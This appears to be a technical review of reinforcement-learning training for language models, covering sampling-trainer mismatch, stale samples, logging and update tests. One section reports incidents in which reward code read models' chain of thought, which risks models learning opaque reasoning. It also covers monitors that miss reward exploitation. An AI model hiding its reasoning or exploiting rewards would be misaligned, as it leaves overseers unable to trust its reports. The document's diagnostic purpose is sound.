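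This is a good reason to look for bugs before turning on a correction, but a run may still need one because ordinary rounding can also ruin it. Corrections based on ratios help developers find bugs because they require the engine's log-probabilities. Developers can log the ratios before any cap or mask changes them, along with the share of tokens that the correction limits. In Yu and colleagues' mixture-of-experts model, CIS limited 3.8% of the tokens, so a much larger share in a similar model would be worth investigating.

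The size of the disagreement can also point to its cause. Li and colleagues found that the numerical difference stayed near 0.02 per token with an 8-bit engine and below 0.001 with a BF16 engine. If the weight copy fails, the engine samples with older weights than the trainer has at that point, so the apparent numerical difference should grow from the first updates. A rise that begins only after hundreds of steps is harder to interpret, because *Beyond Precision* reports one that coincided with a model's collapse.

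## How old can a sample be before it misleads the update?

A sampling engine that matches the trainer bit for bit still produces misleading samples if its weights are outdated. Most large training systems are designed to allow some delay, because waiting for fresh samples leaves expensive processors idle.

In a synchronous system, the engine answers a batch of prompts, then waits for the trainer to update the weights before it starts the next batch. If 127 of 128 answers take two minutes and the last takes ten, the engine spends eight minutes on a single answer. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) reports that with a 7-billion-parameter model on one GPU, vLLM's speed rose almost in proportion to the number of answers it worked on at once, up to 128. An engine with one answer left therefore runs at roughly a hundredth of its speed with 128. Adding GPUs helps little, because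 each then has fewer answers to work on.

### Sampling and training at the same time

An asynchronous system lets the engine keep generating while the trainer updates the weights. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the engine pauses when new weights arrive, loads them, and continues its half-finished answers. One answer can therefore contain tokens from several versions of the policy. Importance ratios still work, because they need only the probability each token had when the engine sampled it.

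AReaL limits the age of its samples by refusing to start new answers too early. With a batch size of $B$, after $i$ training steps, the engine may start answer number $N$ only if

$$\left\lfloor\frac{N-1}{B}\right\rfloor\le i+a$$

The left side is the number of the batch that the answer will join, counting from zero, and $a$ is the maximum age allowed. With $B=100$, $i=10$ and $a=4$, the engine may start answers up to the 1,500th. The trainer will use the 1,500th answer after 14 steps, so it will be at most four steps old. Fu and colleagues set $a$ to 4 for programming and 8 for mathematics.

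| Model and task | Synchronous training | Asynchronous training | Accuracy, synchronous | Accuracy, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, mathematics | 41.0 hours | 14.8 hours | 42.0% | 42.2% |
| 7 billion, mathematics | 57.7 hours | 25.4 hours | 63.0% | 63.1% |
| 14 billion, programming | 48.8 hours | 21.9 hours | 56.7% | 58.1% |
| 32 billion, programming | 51.1 hours | 31.1 hours | 61.2% | 61.0% |

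The paper's headline speedup of 2.77, in the first row, compares AReaL with a synchronous variant of itself. AReaL's speedup over verl, which would have needed an estimated 33.6 hours, is 2.3. Each result comes from a single run.

The accuracy depends on a change to the loss called decoupled PPO. Ordinary PPO measures how far the policy has moved since the engine drew the sample. Suppose a token had a probability of 20% then and has 30% now, just before the trainer uses it. Its ratio starts at 1.5, above the usual limit of 1.2, so a token with a positive advantage contributes nothing. Decoupled PPO clips only the movement within the current training step and puts the earlier movement into a separate weight:

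$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}}{\mu}\,\min\big(uA,\ \mathrm{clip}(u,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),\qquad u=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the probability at sampling time and $\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}$ is the trainer's probability just before the step. In the example, $u$ starts at 1 and the token has a weight of 1.5. Fu and colleagues compared the two losses on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scored 29.3% on AIME 2024 before training.

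| Greatest permitted age, in training steps | Ordinary PPO | Decoupled PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0% | – |
| 1 | 41.8% | 42.1% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 41.8% |
| 4 | 23.3% | 42.2% |
| 8 | 35.7% | 41.0% |
| 16 | 35.8% | 38.7% |
| No limit | 34.0% | 36.9% |

With ordinary PPO, an age limit of 4 did more damage than no limit. Age is an unlikely explanation, and the result is probably due to chance in a single run. It is clearer overall that the separate weight helps at every age but doesn't make very old samples harmless.

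PipelineRL sends new weights to the engine after every update. Piché and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with 128 GPUs and compared this approach with the conventional method, which generates a large set of answers and then makes several updates on it. The conventional method was stable with 32 updates per set and diverged with 64. PipelineRL reached the same reward about twice as fast as the 32-update version, although the conventional method's speed was partly estimated.

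Some of PipelineRL's tokens were more than 50,000 samples old, or about 50 updates. Yet by a standard measure, its data were about as close to the current policy as those of a conventional run with 8 updates per set of samples. Only the first tokens of long answers are that old, while the last ones come from recent weights. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found no difference between age limits of 4 and 8 steps in a PipelineRL setup. It also found that PipelineRL reached a higher final performance than the conventional method, so the way a system handles old samples affects final performance as well as speed.

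### Separating age from rounding

An old sample from a real engine differs from the trainer's policy because of both age and rounding. Li and colleagues separate the two exactly by taking the logarithm of the two-factor ratio from the first section. Let $q$ be the engine's probability for a token, $p_\theta$ the trainer's current probability, and $p_{\mathrm{old}}$ the probability the trainer computes with the weights that the engine used. The result is

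$$\log p_\theta-\log q=\underbrace{\log p_\theta-\log p_{\mathrm{old}}}_{\text{policy lag}}+\underbrace{\log p_{\mathrm{old}}-\log q}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}$$

For example, the engine might give a token a probability of 20% when the trainer would have given it 21% with the same weights and now gives it 30%. The total difference in log-probability is 0.405. The lag in weights accounts for 0.357 of it and the discrepancy between engine and trainer for 0.049 (the parts are rounded). Separating the two requires an extra pass through the model with the old weights.

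The discrepancy barely changes during training, but the lag grows with every update. If $\Delta$ is the total change in the weights since the last copy, a token's lag is approximately $\Delta\cdot\nabla\log p$. This averages to zero over the engine's samples, because the gradient of the log-probability does. The average lag is exactly minus the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one, which grows with the square of $\Delta$:

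$$\sum_v p_{\mathrm{old}}(v)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(v)}{p_{\mathrm{old}}(v)}=-\mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{old}}\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

Doubling the movement should therefore roughly quadruple the average lag. Up to step 20, the average lag in Qwen3-0.6B was between 110 and 150 times the squared length of $\Delta$, whichever of two corrections the trainer used.

### How a biased update enlarges the next lag

Suppose a token leads to wrong answers, and its probability was 10% when the engine last received weights. The trainer has since lowered it to 1%. An engine with the current weights would rarely draw the token, so the trainer would rarely push it down further. The outdated engine still draws it 10% of the time, and without an importance weight the trainer pushes it down as if it were still common. This moves the trainer's policy further from the engine's, which makes the next update even less appropriate.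 If a token leads to right answers, the outdated engine draws it too rarely, so its probability rises more slowly.

Li and colleagues saw this asymmetry with score centering, which uses no importance weights. At step 20, the average lag was −0.66 for tokens with a negative advantage and −0.37 for tokens with a positive one. With importance sampling, the two groups had the same lag, because the weights cancel the excess, as a weight of 0.1 would in the example.

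They write the feedback as

$$\Delta_{k+1}=\Delta_k+\eta\,(g_k+b_k),\qquad b_k\approx-M\Delta_k$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g_k$ the gradient from fresh samples, and $b_k$ the bias due to the lag. The matrix $M$ depends on the correction. In directions where it has a negative eigenvalue, the bias pushes the weights further the way they have already moved. In directions with a positive eigenvalue, it holds them back.

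To see why copying the weights helps, suppose the model has only one weight. Each update moves it by 0.1, plus 10% of the distance it has moved since the last copy.

| Updates between copies | Total distance after 40 updates |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 11.5 |
| 40 | 44.3 |

A short delay does little harm, but each doubling does more harm than the last. Halving the learning rate halves both parts of the update, so 20 updates move the weights about as far as 10 did at the original rate (1.65 against 1.59). Li and colleagues also found that the distance in their runs depended only on the product of the learning rate and the number of updates. The exponential growth in this model can't last, and they report that their approximation stops working once the average lag exceeds 1, soon after step 20.

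### Effective sample size

Importance weights break the feedback only while no few samples dominate the batch. The effective sample size measures this. For $N$ samples with weights $w_i$, it is

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{N\sum_i w_i^2}$$

This is 1 if all weights are equal. For weights of 1, 1, 1 and 9, the sum is 12 and the sum of squares is 84, so the result is 12² / (4 × 84), or about 0.43. The four samples are equivalent to about 1.7 equally weighted ones. If the weights average 1, the formula reduces to 1 divided by the average squared weight, which is the version in the previous section. Li and colleagues use that version for single tokens.

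If the token lags $\ell$ follow a bell curve, their average $m$ determines the effective sample size. The ratios $e^{\ell}$ must average 1 over the old policy's samples, so the variance of the lags must be $-2m$. The average squared ratio is then $e^{2m+2(-2m)}=e^{-2m}$. The effective sample size, as a fraction of the actual sample size, is the reciprocal, $e^{2m}$, which falls to one half when the average lag reaches −0.35.

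Real lags take extreme values more often than a bell curve predicts. In Qwen3-1.7B, the effective sample size was below 50% of the batch at an average lag of −0.15, where the formula gives 74%. A few tokens with very large ratios caused the drop, while the average lag still looked harmless.

### Forty updates with an engine that never changes

To test corrections under severe lag, Li and colleagues left the engine at its initial weights for 40 updates on the Countdown number puzzle. Each update used 64 problems with eight answers each. The table gives final accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs for the two smaller models. The Qwen3-8B results come from single runs.

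| Method | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.2 | 33.4 | 35.4 |
| On-policy training | 46.5 | 57.6 | 55.3 |
| Plain policy gradient | 0.2 | – | 0.0 |
| Score centering | 12.2 | 15.9 | 51.4 |
| Importance sampling | 20.9 | 0.5 | 51.0 |
| Importance sampling with centering | 32.0 | – | 51.8 |
| Importance sampling with extra weight copies | – | 36.6 | 50.4 |
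| Discrepancy-lag correction | 31.7 | 51.9 | 49.6 |

The last row is the paper's own method. It multiplies each token by its lag ratio, measures PPO's clip from the engine's weights, and subtracts the drift from the numerical discrepancy. It also copies the trainer's weights to the engine whenever the effective sample size of the lag ratios falls below one half.

On Qwen3-1.7B, importance sampling crossed that threshold at step 11, the same step at which the model began to diverge from models trained on fresh samples. By step 30, the difference had reached 152 times the normal variation between runs. The timing supports the explanation, but it doesn't show that the critical value is one half. The effective sample size seems to have dropped from about three quarters to less than half in a single step, so a threshold of 60% would have fit just as well.

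Much of the new method's advantage on this model comes from the weight copies. Each of its three runs made only one, at step 20, 35 or 36. Without any copies, two of the three runs ended less accurate than the untrained model. In those two runs, the model had shifted probability to tokens that the old engine almost never sampled. About 90% of its divergence from the initial model, measured on the trained model's own answers, came from tokens that the initial model gave less than 0.1% probability. Importance weights and clipping can't act on a token that never appears in the batch, and such a token doesn't affect the effective sample size either.

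On the other two models, the method did no better than importance sampling with centering. It took 113 seconds per update, about 19 of them spent on an unnecessary calculation, while on-policy training took 50. Copying the weights took at most 1.5 seconds. For this exact task, copying them after every update is the better choice, because short puzzle answers take only a few seconds to generate. The experiment shows how corrections behave under heavy lag, but not how much time they would save on long answers.

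### Samples that are old by mistake

The engine in this experiment behaves just like one whose weight copies fail. The copies can fail silently, for instance if the engine skips weights with unrecognized names. The rest of the system then treats every sample as fresh.

An engine that fails to load new weights can cause a worse error than a planned delay of the same length. If the trainer recomputes the old probabilities, it uses the weights that the engine should have, so all ratios start at 1. The loss then doesn't reflect the lag, and the clip can't limit it. When Li and colleagues ran PPO this way with an engine whose weights never changed, accuracy fell to 0.0% on Qwen3-0.6B and, in a single run, to 20.7% on Qwen3-8B. Decoupled PPO also clips relative to the recomputed probabilities, but its separate importance weight would still reflect the lag, provided that the sampling probabilities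 $\mu$ come from the engine.

As noted in the previous section, a failed copy looks like a numerical discrepancy that grows from the first updates. In these experiments, each update of lag added about 0.7 to the total discrepancy over a whole answer, so the growth should be visible within a few updates, though a lower learning rate would slow it.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while the main model stays fixed. If the engine never loads the adapter, every sample comes from the original model. Adapters usually start with values that have no effect, so the engine and the trainer agree perfectly before the first update, and developers need to compare them after that update to catch the error.

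The engine's KV cache, which stores results for earlier tokens, can be outdated even when the weights are current. When new weights arrive, AReaL discards the cache and recomputes it, while PipelineRL keeps it to save time. Piché and colleagues tested this choice at three points in training, with answers of up to 2,048 tokens and a lag of up to 32 updates. Keeping the old cache raised the KL divergence from the current policy only slightly.

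That finding covers computations stored and reused within one answer. Many engines also reuse stored computations when the same prompt comes up again. If the software doesn't clear them after copying in new weights, a prompt that returns much later could start from computations made with much older weights. The recorded probabilities would still be the ones the engine used, but no single set of weights would reproduce them.

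In two cases described earlier, PipelineRL's move to a new version of vLLM and prime-rl's faulty checkpoint loading, developers noticed the problem because the training curves differed from those of an earlier run. A team starting a new project would have no earlier run to compare against.

### Slowing down, dropping tokens or copying sooner

Instead of copying the weights sooner, a trainer can take smaller steps when its samples are poor. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, propose this in a method called VCPO. It multiplies the learning rate by

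$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{ESS}_{\text{current}}}{\mathrm{ESS}_{\text{on-policy}}}}$$

so a fall to a quarter of the on-policy value halves the learning rate. The square root comes from a rule of thumb for the Adam optimizer, by which a batch four times as large allows a learning rate twice as high.

VCPO also changes the baseline to an average of the rewards, weighted by each answer's squared importance weight times its squared gradient length. Suppose the answers with weights 1, 1, 1 and 9 earn rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, and their gradients are equally long. With the ordinary baseline, the mean reward of 0.25, the last answer contributes 9 × 0.75, or 6.75, and each of the others contributes −0.25. VCPO's baseline is 81 / 84, or about 0.964. The last answer then contributes 0.32 and each of the others −0.96, so the last answer no longer dominates the update.

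Huang and colleagues report that VCPO stayed stable with samples up to 128 steps old. On a long tool-use task with a lag of two steps, it matched the best accuracy of synchronous training in 42 hours instead of 105. They compute the effective sample size from whole-answer weights, in which the token ratios multiply together, so their values aren't comparable with the per-token threshold of one half.

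M2PO, another method, drops tokens from the loss until a measure of the spread of the importance ratios falls below a limit. In the test with Qwen3-8B and an unchanging engine, M2PO ended at 0.0% and VCPO at 42.6%. Each figure comes from a single run by the developers of a competing method. Forty updates may also be too few for VCPO, which deliberately slows down.

Lowering the learning rate as the delay grows is simpler than any of these methods. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters without correcting for lag. They varied the learning rate and the delay $S$, the number of updates between weight copies. The highest stable learning rate was roughly proportional to $1/S$, so a team that doubles the delay should halve the learning rate.

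A lower learning rate can also just postpone the collapse. Among the unstable runs, the number of updates before the collapse was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate. Training at a tenth of the rate could therefore stretch 30 good updates to about 300 without making the run stable, so a few hundred good updates after lowering the rate don't show whether the problem is solved. Song and colleagues count a run as stable if it doesn't collapse before it ends, so the boundary they measured could shift in longer runs.

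### Why no number of steps is safe

Li and colleagues also tested a more realistic delay, in which Qwen3-1.7B received new weights after every update and samples were 2.85 versions old on average and never more than four. The plain policy gradient failed even with this delay, although training in other experiments worked with far older samples.

| Experiment | Correction | Greatest age | Result |
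|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | None | 4 updates | Accuracy of 0.0% |
| Li and colleagues | Importance weights for tokens | 4 updates | 52.9%, compared with 56.8% on-policy |
| Fu and colleagues | Decoupled PPO | 8 training steps | 41.0%, compared with 42.0% on-policy |
| Huang and colleagues | Importance weights for whole answers | 10 updates | Collapse |
| Piché and colleagues, conventional method | Importance weights for tokens | 32 updates per set | Stable, but slower to learn late in training |
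| Piché and colleagues, conventional method | Importance weights for tokens | 64 updates per set | Divergence |
| Huang and colleagues | VCPO | 128 updates | Stable |

These ages aren't all measured in the same unit. One of AReaL's training steps contains several updates, so a limit of 8 steps allows more than 8 updates. The maximum age is also a poor measure of how old a batch is overall. In the conventional method, the first update on a set uses fresh samples and only the last uses the oldest, whereas PipelineRL mixes old and new tokens within each answer.

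Even with identical definitions, the same number of updates can move the policy different distances, depending on the learning rate, the optimizer and the model. Without a weight copy, importance sampling failed after 11 updates on Qwen3-1.7B but lasted all 40 on Qwen3-8B.

A limit on the effective sample size adapts to these differences because it depends on the change in probabilities rather than the number of updates. But one of the three Qwen3-1.7B runs that combined importance sampling with this trigger still collapsed and wrote answers up to the length limit. To look for the shift to tokens the engine never draws, a team can sample some answers with the trainer's current weights and check their probability under the engine's older weights.

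## Why do reward, loss and KL curves miss these errors?

Teams training a model with RL usually watch the reward, the loss, the gradient norm, a KL divergence and a benchmark score. Most of these can look healthy even when a sign is flipped. In the earlier example, the model starts with a 25% probability on each of four answers, one of which is right. If the code flips the reward's sign before computing the advantages, one update with a step size of 1 and $\varepsilon=0.2$ would change the curves as follows.

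| Curve | Correct code | Reversed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward straight from the checker | 0.25 → 0.37 | 0.25 → 0.16 |
| Reward that the advantage code receives | 0.25 → 0.37 | −0.25 → −0.16 |
| Loss on the batch | 0 → −0.16 | 0 → −0.14 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| KL divergence from the original model | 0 → 0.037 | 0 → 0.025 |

Only the reward straight from the checker moves the wrong way.

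### Reward

The reward curve shows how well the sampled answers scored, so it is the most useful of the five, but only if the team logs the reward before other code changes it. If they log it after the sign reversal, the curve rises while the model gets worse. A negative average would look odd with rewards of 0 and 1, but a reward model like the one in the GPT-2 incident can give scores of either sign, so its curve could look normal.

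Logging the reward after normalization doesn't help either, because GRPO's advantages average zero in every group, whatever the model writes. In PPO, the logged reward may include the KL penalty. The total can then rise because the policy has moved back towards the reference model, even if the answers haven't improved.

Errors that only slow learning are hard to detect even from the raw reward. If the engine never loads new weights, the reward stays flat, just as it would if the task were too hard for the model. A rising reward doesn't guarantee a better model either. Verma mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and recommends checking the separate components of the reward first when the two diverge. A faulty reward is a common cause of such a gap, but a faulty update could also be responsible.

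### Loss and gradient length

An optimizer lowers whatever loss the code gives it. A falling loss therefore shows that the optimizer works, not that the loss has the right formula or sign. In the table, the loss falls by almost the same amount in both columns.

Averaging the loss over a batch can also hide a faulty update, because changes with opposite signs cancel. Suppose half the tokens have an advantage of +1 and half have −1, and a faulty update makes every token 10% more likely. The loss falls by 0.1 on the positive-advantage tokens and rises by 0.1 on the negative-advantage ones, so the average doesn't change. A correct update that made the positive-advantage tokens 10% more likely and the negative-advantage ones 10% less likely would lower the loss by 0.1 on both groups. Splitting the loss by the sign of the advantage separates these cases. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch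 in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* found the skew in its GRPO runs this way.

The gradient norm doesn't depend on the gradient's direction, so it stays the same if every sign is reversed. It drops to zero when the mask is empty and grows very large when gradients explode, so it can be used to detect both problems. An error that shrinks the gradient to a tenth of its correct size also changes the norm, but a team without a correct run to compare against wouldn't know what value to expect.

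The gradient can also spike too late to serve as a warning. In the *Diagnosing* paper's REINFORCE runs, the loss and the gradient were visibly disturbed when the reward collapsed. In GRPO, when the trainer recomputed the old probabilities, the reward was falling long before the gradient spiked. When the engine supplied them, the reward fell without comparably large spikes in the loss.

### KL divergence

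A chart labelled "KL" may compare the policy with the reference model, with the policy that generated the samples, or with the same weights run in the inference engine. Each comparison measures only how much two distributions differ, so it doesn't show whether the policy has improved. In the GPT-2 incident, an adaptive KL penalty would have held the KL divergence at its target while the text got worse.

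The *Diagnosing* paper tracked the KL divergence between the current policy and the old one, using the k1 and k3 estimates. In the GRPO run where the trainer recomputed the old probabilities, both estimates stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps and close to those from the run with the matched engine, while the reward fell by more than half.

KL curves miss these errors partly because k1 can be positive or negative. If one token's log-ratio is +0.2 and another's is −0.2, their k1 values cancel. This is the paper's explanation for why k1 was even lower than in the matched run. But cancellation can't explain the flat k3 curve, because k3 is never negative. For the same two tokens, it is 0.021 and 0.019.

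The more important reason is that, with recomputed values, the estimates compare current and old probabilities that both come from the trainer, so the engine's disagreement never enters the calculation. In the run where the engine supplied the old probability, k1 and k3 both rose noticeably. The same kind of mismatch can therefore produce a flat or a rising curve, depending on where the software gets the old probability.

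An average can also hide a few extreme tokens. If 999 tokens have log-ratios of 0.001 and one has a log-ratio of 1, the average k3 is about 0.0007, which is less than the 0.001 that Thinking Machines measured in a run with ordinary kernels.

### Benchmark score

A benchmark score is largely independent of the training code, so it can expose a wrong sign even if every training chart looks fine. The score is much less sensitive to small errors. Verma reports that the ranking of models changed when he expanded an evaluation from 36 samples to 500. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 8.3 percentage points with 36 samples and 2.2 with 500. The averaging error in supervised training lowered the score by 0.8 points. To distinguish such a difference from sampling noise with reasonable confidence, a team would need about 31,000 independent answers from each model, even before accounting for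 variation between training runs.

Some models have improved on benchmarks after training with random rewards, so a benchmark gain doesn't prove that the model learned from the reward. A model can also change while its accuracy stays steady. *Evaluation Blindness* cites a study of AI agents in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluations while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5.

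Comparing the benchmark with the training reward can reveal more than either curve alone. If benchmark scores for the trainer's saved weights improve while the training reward stays flat, the engine may not be receiving those weights.

### Was the error in TRL impossible to detect?

*Evaluation Blindness* tries to define the general problem. A system has evaluation blindness if it is failing while its measurements look, within some tolerance, like those of a healthy system, and no other signal in use reveals the failure. The paper expresses this as a function $\delta(s,\mathcal{M})$, where $s$ is the system's state and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of measurements in use. The function is 1 if any measurement is outside its normal range, and 0 otherwise. A failure with $\delta=0$ stays hidden until someone adds a measurement or inspects the output, or the harm appears elsewhere.

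The paper calls the blindness incidental if the available signals would reveal the failure but nobody measures them correctly. It calls the blindness structural if no function of the available signals would reveal the failure. Another chart can fix incidental blindness, but structural blindness requires a new source of information, such as human ratings.

The paper classifies the error in TRL's KL correction (pull request 6594) as structural. It claims that no measurement during training could have exposed the wrong gradient without comparison to an external specification. But its table lists another way to detect the error, which is to audit the ratios for each token. The trainer already computes those ratios, and printing the ones used in the KL correction would have shown the same number for every token of an answer instead of a different number for each. By the paper's definition, the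 error should therefore be classified as incidental.

Comparing the gradient with that of a reference implementation would have been a stronger test and would have exposed the wrong gradients in the earlier two-token example. The reference implementation can be a few lines of slow, simple code. The test has to use a policy that has already moved away from the reference model, because if the two are identical, the penalty's gradient is zero with or without the bug.

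Checking the program against reference code is still a comparison with a specification, because someone has to write the reference code from the published formula. Nobody can tell from a set of numbers that a program optimizes the wrong formula unless someone has stated the right one. But the same applies to most errors in a loss function, and software can repeat the comparison automatically after every change to the code. The narrower claim, that the loss, reward and benchmark scores would all have looked normal, is plausible, but the paper's account of the bug includes no training curves to support it.

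### Errors that large developers found late

Anthropic's alignment risk update for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) discloses a technical error that allowed reward code to read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Anthropic generally avoids training against this text. A model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which would make the text less useful for detecting bad behaviour.

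The error affected about 8% of RL episodes, which came from tasks in graphical user interfaces, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments. In some cases, the reward code included preference models. The same error affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the final model's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

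This error changes what the reward code reads, one step before the other errors, which affect what happens to the reward afterwards. It is just as hard to see on a chart because the code still returns a plausible score and the model still learns to raise it.

In its critique *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety organization Redwood Research infers from the error's effect on three models that it went unnoticed for a long time. The critique also describes a separate, earlier error in training Opus 4.6 that exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training.

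Redwood Research speculates that someone who read 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have found the larger error. This is plausible if the reader knew what to look for, because 100 random episodes have a 99.98% chance of including at least one affected episode when the error rate is 8%, though only a 1% chance when it is 0.01%. For larger-scale checks, Redwood proposes changing only the reasoning in a sample and testing whether the reward changes.

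OpenAI found a similar error in its training, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Some graders, language models whose scores feed into the reward, had access to the reasoning of the models in training. OpenAI discovered this by running a system it had built to detect such access automatically on past training runs. OpenAI used the affected grader in 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

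OpenAI then checked for damage and found that access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the grader's rewards. A score for how well the reasoning reveals the model's behaviour also stayed fairly constant. For a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI repeated the training and found that the error had not affected this score. Redwood Research considers this moderately strong evidence that the error did little harm.

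The review also explains how these measurements could have missed harm. Suppose the model mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowered the reward only in those. That would be 15 in a million episodes (the review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake), but the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. The comparison of graders couldn't have ruled this out, because two graders without access to the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time just because their prompts differ slightly, and that would hide a much smaller effect of access.

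### What to log instead

The most useful records preserve what the usual curves average away or overwrite.

| Record | In a healthy run | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Checker's reward next to each advantage | Better answers in a group have higher advantages | A flipped sign before the loss |
| Average ratio of trainer to engine probability, before any cap | Close to 1 | Sampling filters, the wrong temperature |
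| Largest and average difference in log-probability | No clusters at message boundaries | Wrong tokens, rewritten templates |
| Change in log-probability, split by the sign of the advantage | Mostly up for positive and down for negative | Updates that favour tokens regardless of reward |
| Effective sample size | Close to 1, or steady if samples are old by design | Samples that are too far from the current policy |
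| Weight version of each rollout | Within the permitted age | Late or failed weight copies |
| Sample texts with masks and special tokens visible | Text that fits the task | Extreme behaviour, wrong masks |

Swift's documentation page *Training-Inference-Mismatch* describes a setting in the fine-tuning library, `--log_rollout_offpolicy_metrics true`, that logs the disagreement between engine and trainer without changing the loss. A team can use it to see the size of the mismatch before deciding on a correction.

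The average ratio is a good test because its correct value is known to be 1. In the earlier example with three tokens, the average is 0.9 if top-p removes one of them and the engine reports the filtered probabilities. The average is 1.15 if the engine samples at a temperature of 0.5 but reports the probabilities from before scaling, while the trainer applies the temperature. The test doesn't detect a filter if the engine reports unfiltered probabilities. A small batch can also leave out the rare, very large ratios, so the average should cover many tokens.

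Swift logs the largest and smallest difference in log-perplexity, which is minus the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer. These values identify unusual answers, but they miss unusual tokens because of the averaging. A single token with a log-probability difference of 1 changes the log-perplexity of a 1,000-token answer by only 0.001, so the team also needs to log the largest single-token difference.

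Its measure of spread for whole answers, a chi-squared divergence, has a similar limit. It uses the geometric mean of the token ratios, which keeps the values comparable with those for single tokens. The earlier 8,000-token answer, whose exact weight is about 3,000, has a geometric mean of only 1.001. A low divergence therefore doesn't mean that exact weights for whole answers would be safe to use.

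Correction metrics, like the loss, should be split by the sign of the advantage. Swift offers a correction that removes an answer only if its advantage is negative and its tokens have become much less likely since sampling. If it removes one of the three wrong answers in the four-rollout example, the remaining advantages add up to +0.58 instead of zero. This imbalance is intentional, but a team should know how often it occurs. The overall share of removed answers would not show that they all had negative advantages.

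A weight version number may record only which weights the engine was supposed to load. A checksum that the engine computes from the weights in its memory would also reveal whether the copy skipped any. In an asynchronous system, each answer may need several version numbers, because the weights can change while the engine is generating it.

Reading samples is slow, but it can reveal a fault that nobody thought to measure. Showing the answers with the highest and lowest advantages alongside the checker's rewards lets a reader see whether the update favours the right ones. Because people can't read everything, developers also use language models to monitor training. Anthropic tested a key part of its monitoring on realistic examples of models exploiting their reward, and it detected about 90% of them often enough to rate them as a severe issue. It did not reliably detect one example in which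 a model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. Such a monitor looks for suspicious behaviour, so it could also miss a coding error that leaves the text looking ordinary.

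## How can one check that a single update follows the reward?

A team can find many of these errors before a long run by testing a single update on cases with known results. The first checks take seconds and need no language model, while the last needs the whole training system.

### Three tokens solved by hand

Take a policy that can write only three tokens, each with a probability of 1/3. The first token earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. Let $z_k$ be the raw score (logit) of token $k$, $p_k$ its probability, $r_k$ its reward, and $J=\sum_k p_k r_k$ the expected reward. The gradient is

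$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_k}=p_k\,(r_k-J)$$

With $J=1/3$, this gives 0.222 for the first token and −0.111 for each of the others. Raising the first token's score from 0 to 0.01 confirms the first value, since the expected reward rises from 0.33333 to 0.33556, or about 0.22 per unit of score.

The test replaces the language model with three adjustable numbers and sends the rewards through the trainer's own code:

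```python
logits = torch.zeros(3, requires_grad=True)
logp = torch.log_softmax(logits, dim=0)
adv = compute_advantages(torch.tensor([1.0, 0.0, 0.0]))
loss = policy_loss(logp, old_logp=logp.detach(), advantages=adv)
loss.backward()
print(-logits.grad)  # expected: 0.222, -0.111, -0.111
```

`compute_advantages` and `policy_loss` stand for the functions the real run uses. A test that reimplemented their formulas would check only the reimplementation. The last line has a minus sign because the optimizer moves against the gradient of the loss. The batch contains each token once, in proportion to its probability, so there is no sampling noise and the numbers should match to several digits.

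| Result | What the code does |
|---|---|
| 0.222, −0.111, −0.111 | Subtracts the mean reward and averages over tokens |
| 0.471, −0.236, −0.236 | Also divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does |
| 0.385, −0.192, −0.192 | The same, but divides the squared deviations by two instead of three |
| 0.667, −0.333, −0.333 | Adds up the tokens' losses instead of averaging them |
| −0.222, 0.111, 0.111 | Reverses the sign |
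| 0, 0, 0 | Cuts the link between the loss and the weights, or masks everything |

The test can also detect alignment errors if the answer has two tokens and each position has its own score. If the code pairs each token with its neighbour's log-probability, the gradient appears at the wrong position.

A missing baseline passes this test, because a constant baseline has no effect on a batch that matches the policy's probabilities exactly. Broken clipping passes too, because all ratios are 1. To test the clip, a developer can set the old probabilities by hand. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token's contribution to the gradient of the objective, taken with respect to its log-probability, should be:

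| Ratio | Advantage | Right contribution | If the code takes the larger term instead of the smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

This mistake is easy to make because some programs write the loss as the larger of two negated terms, which is correct, while others take the smaller of the two terms and then negate it.

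The KL penalty needs its own test case, in which all rewards are equal and the policy has already moved away from the reference model. Testing the penalty separately from the reward helps to locate a sign error. If the GPT-2 bug reversed the sign of the score once and that of the penalty twice, only the reward test would have failed.

### Changes that should make no difference

Nobody can solve a real model's gradient by hand, but some changes to the input should have no effect on a correct update.

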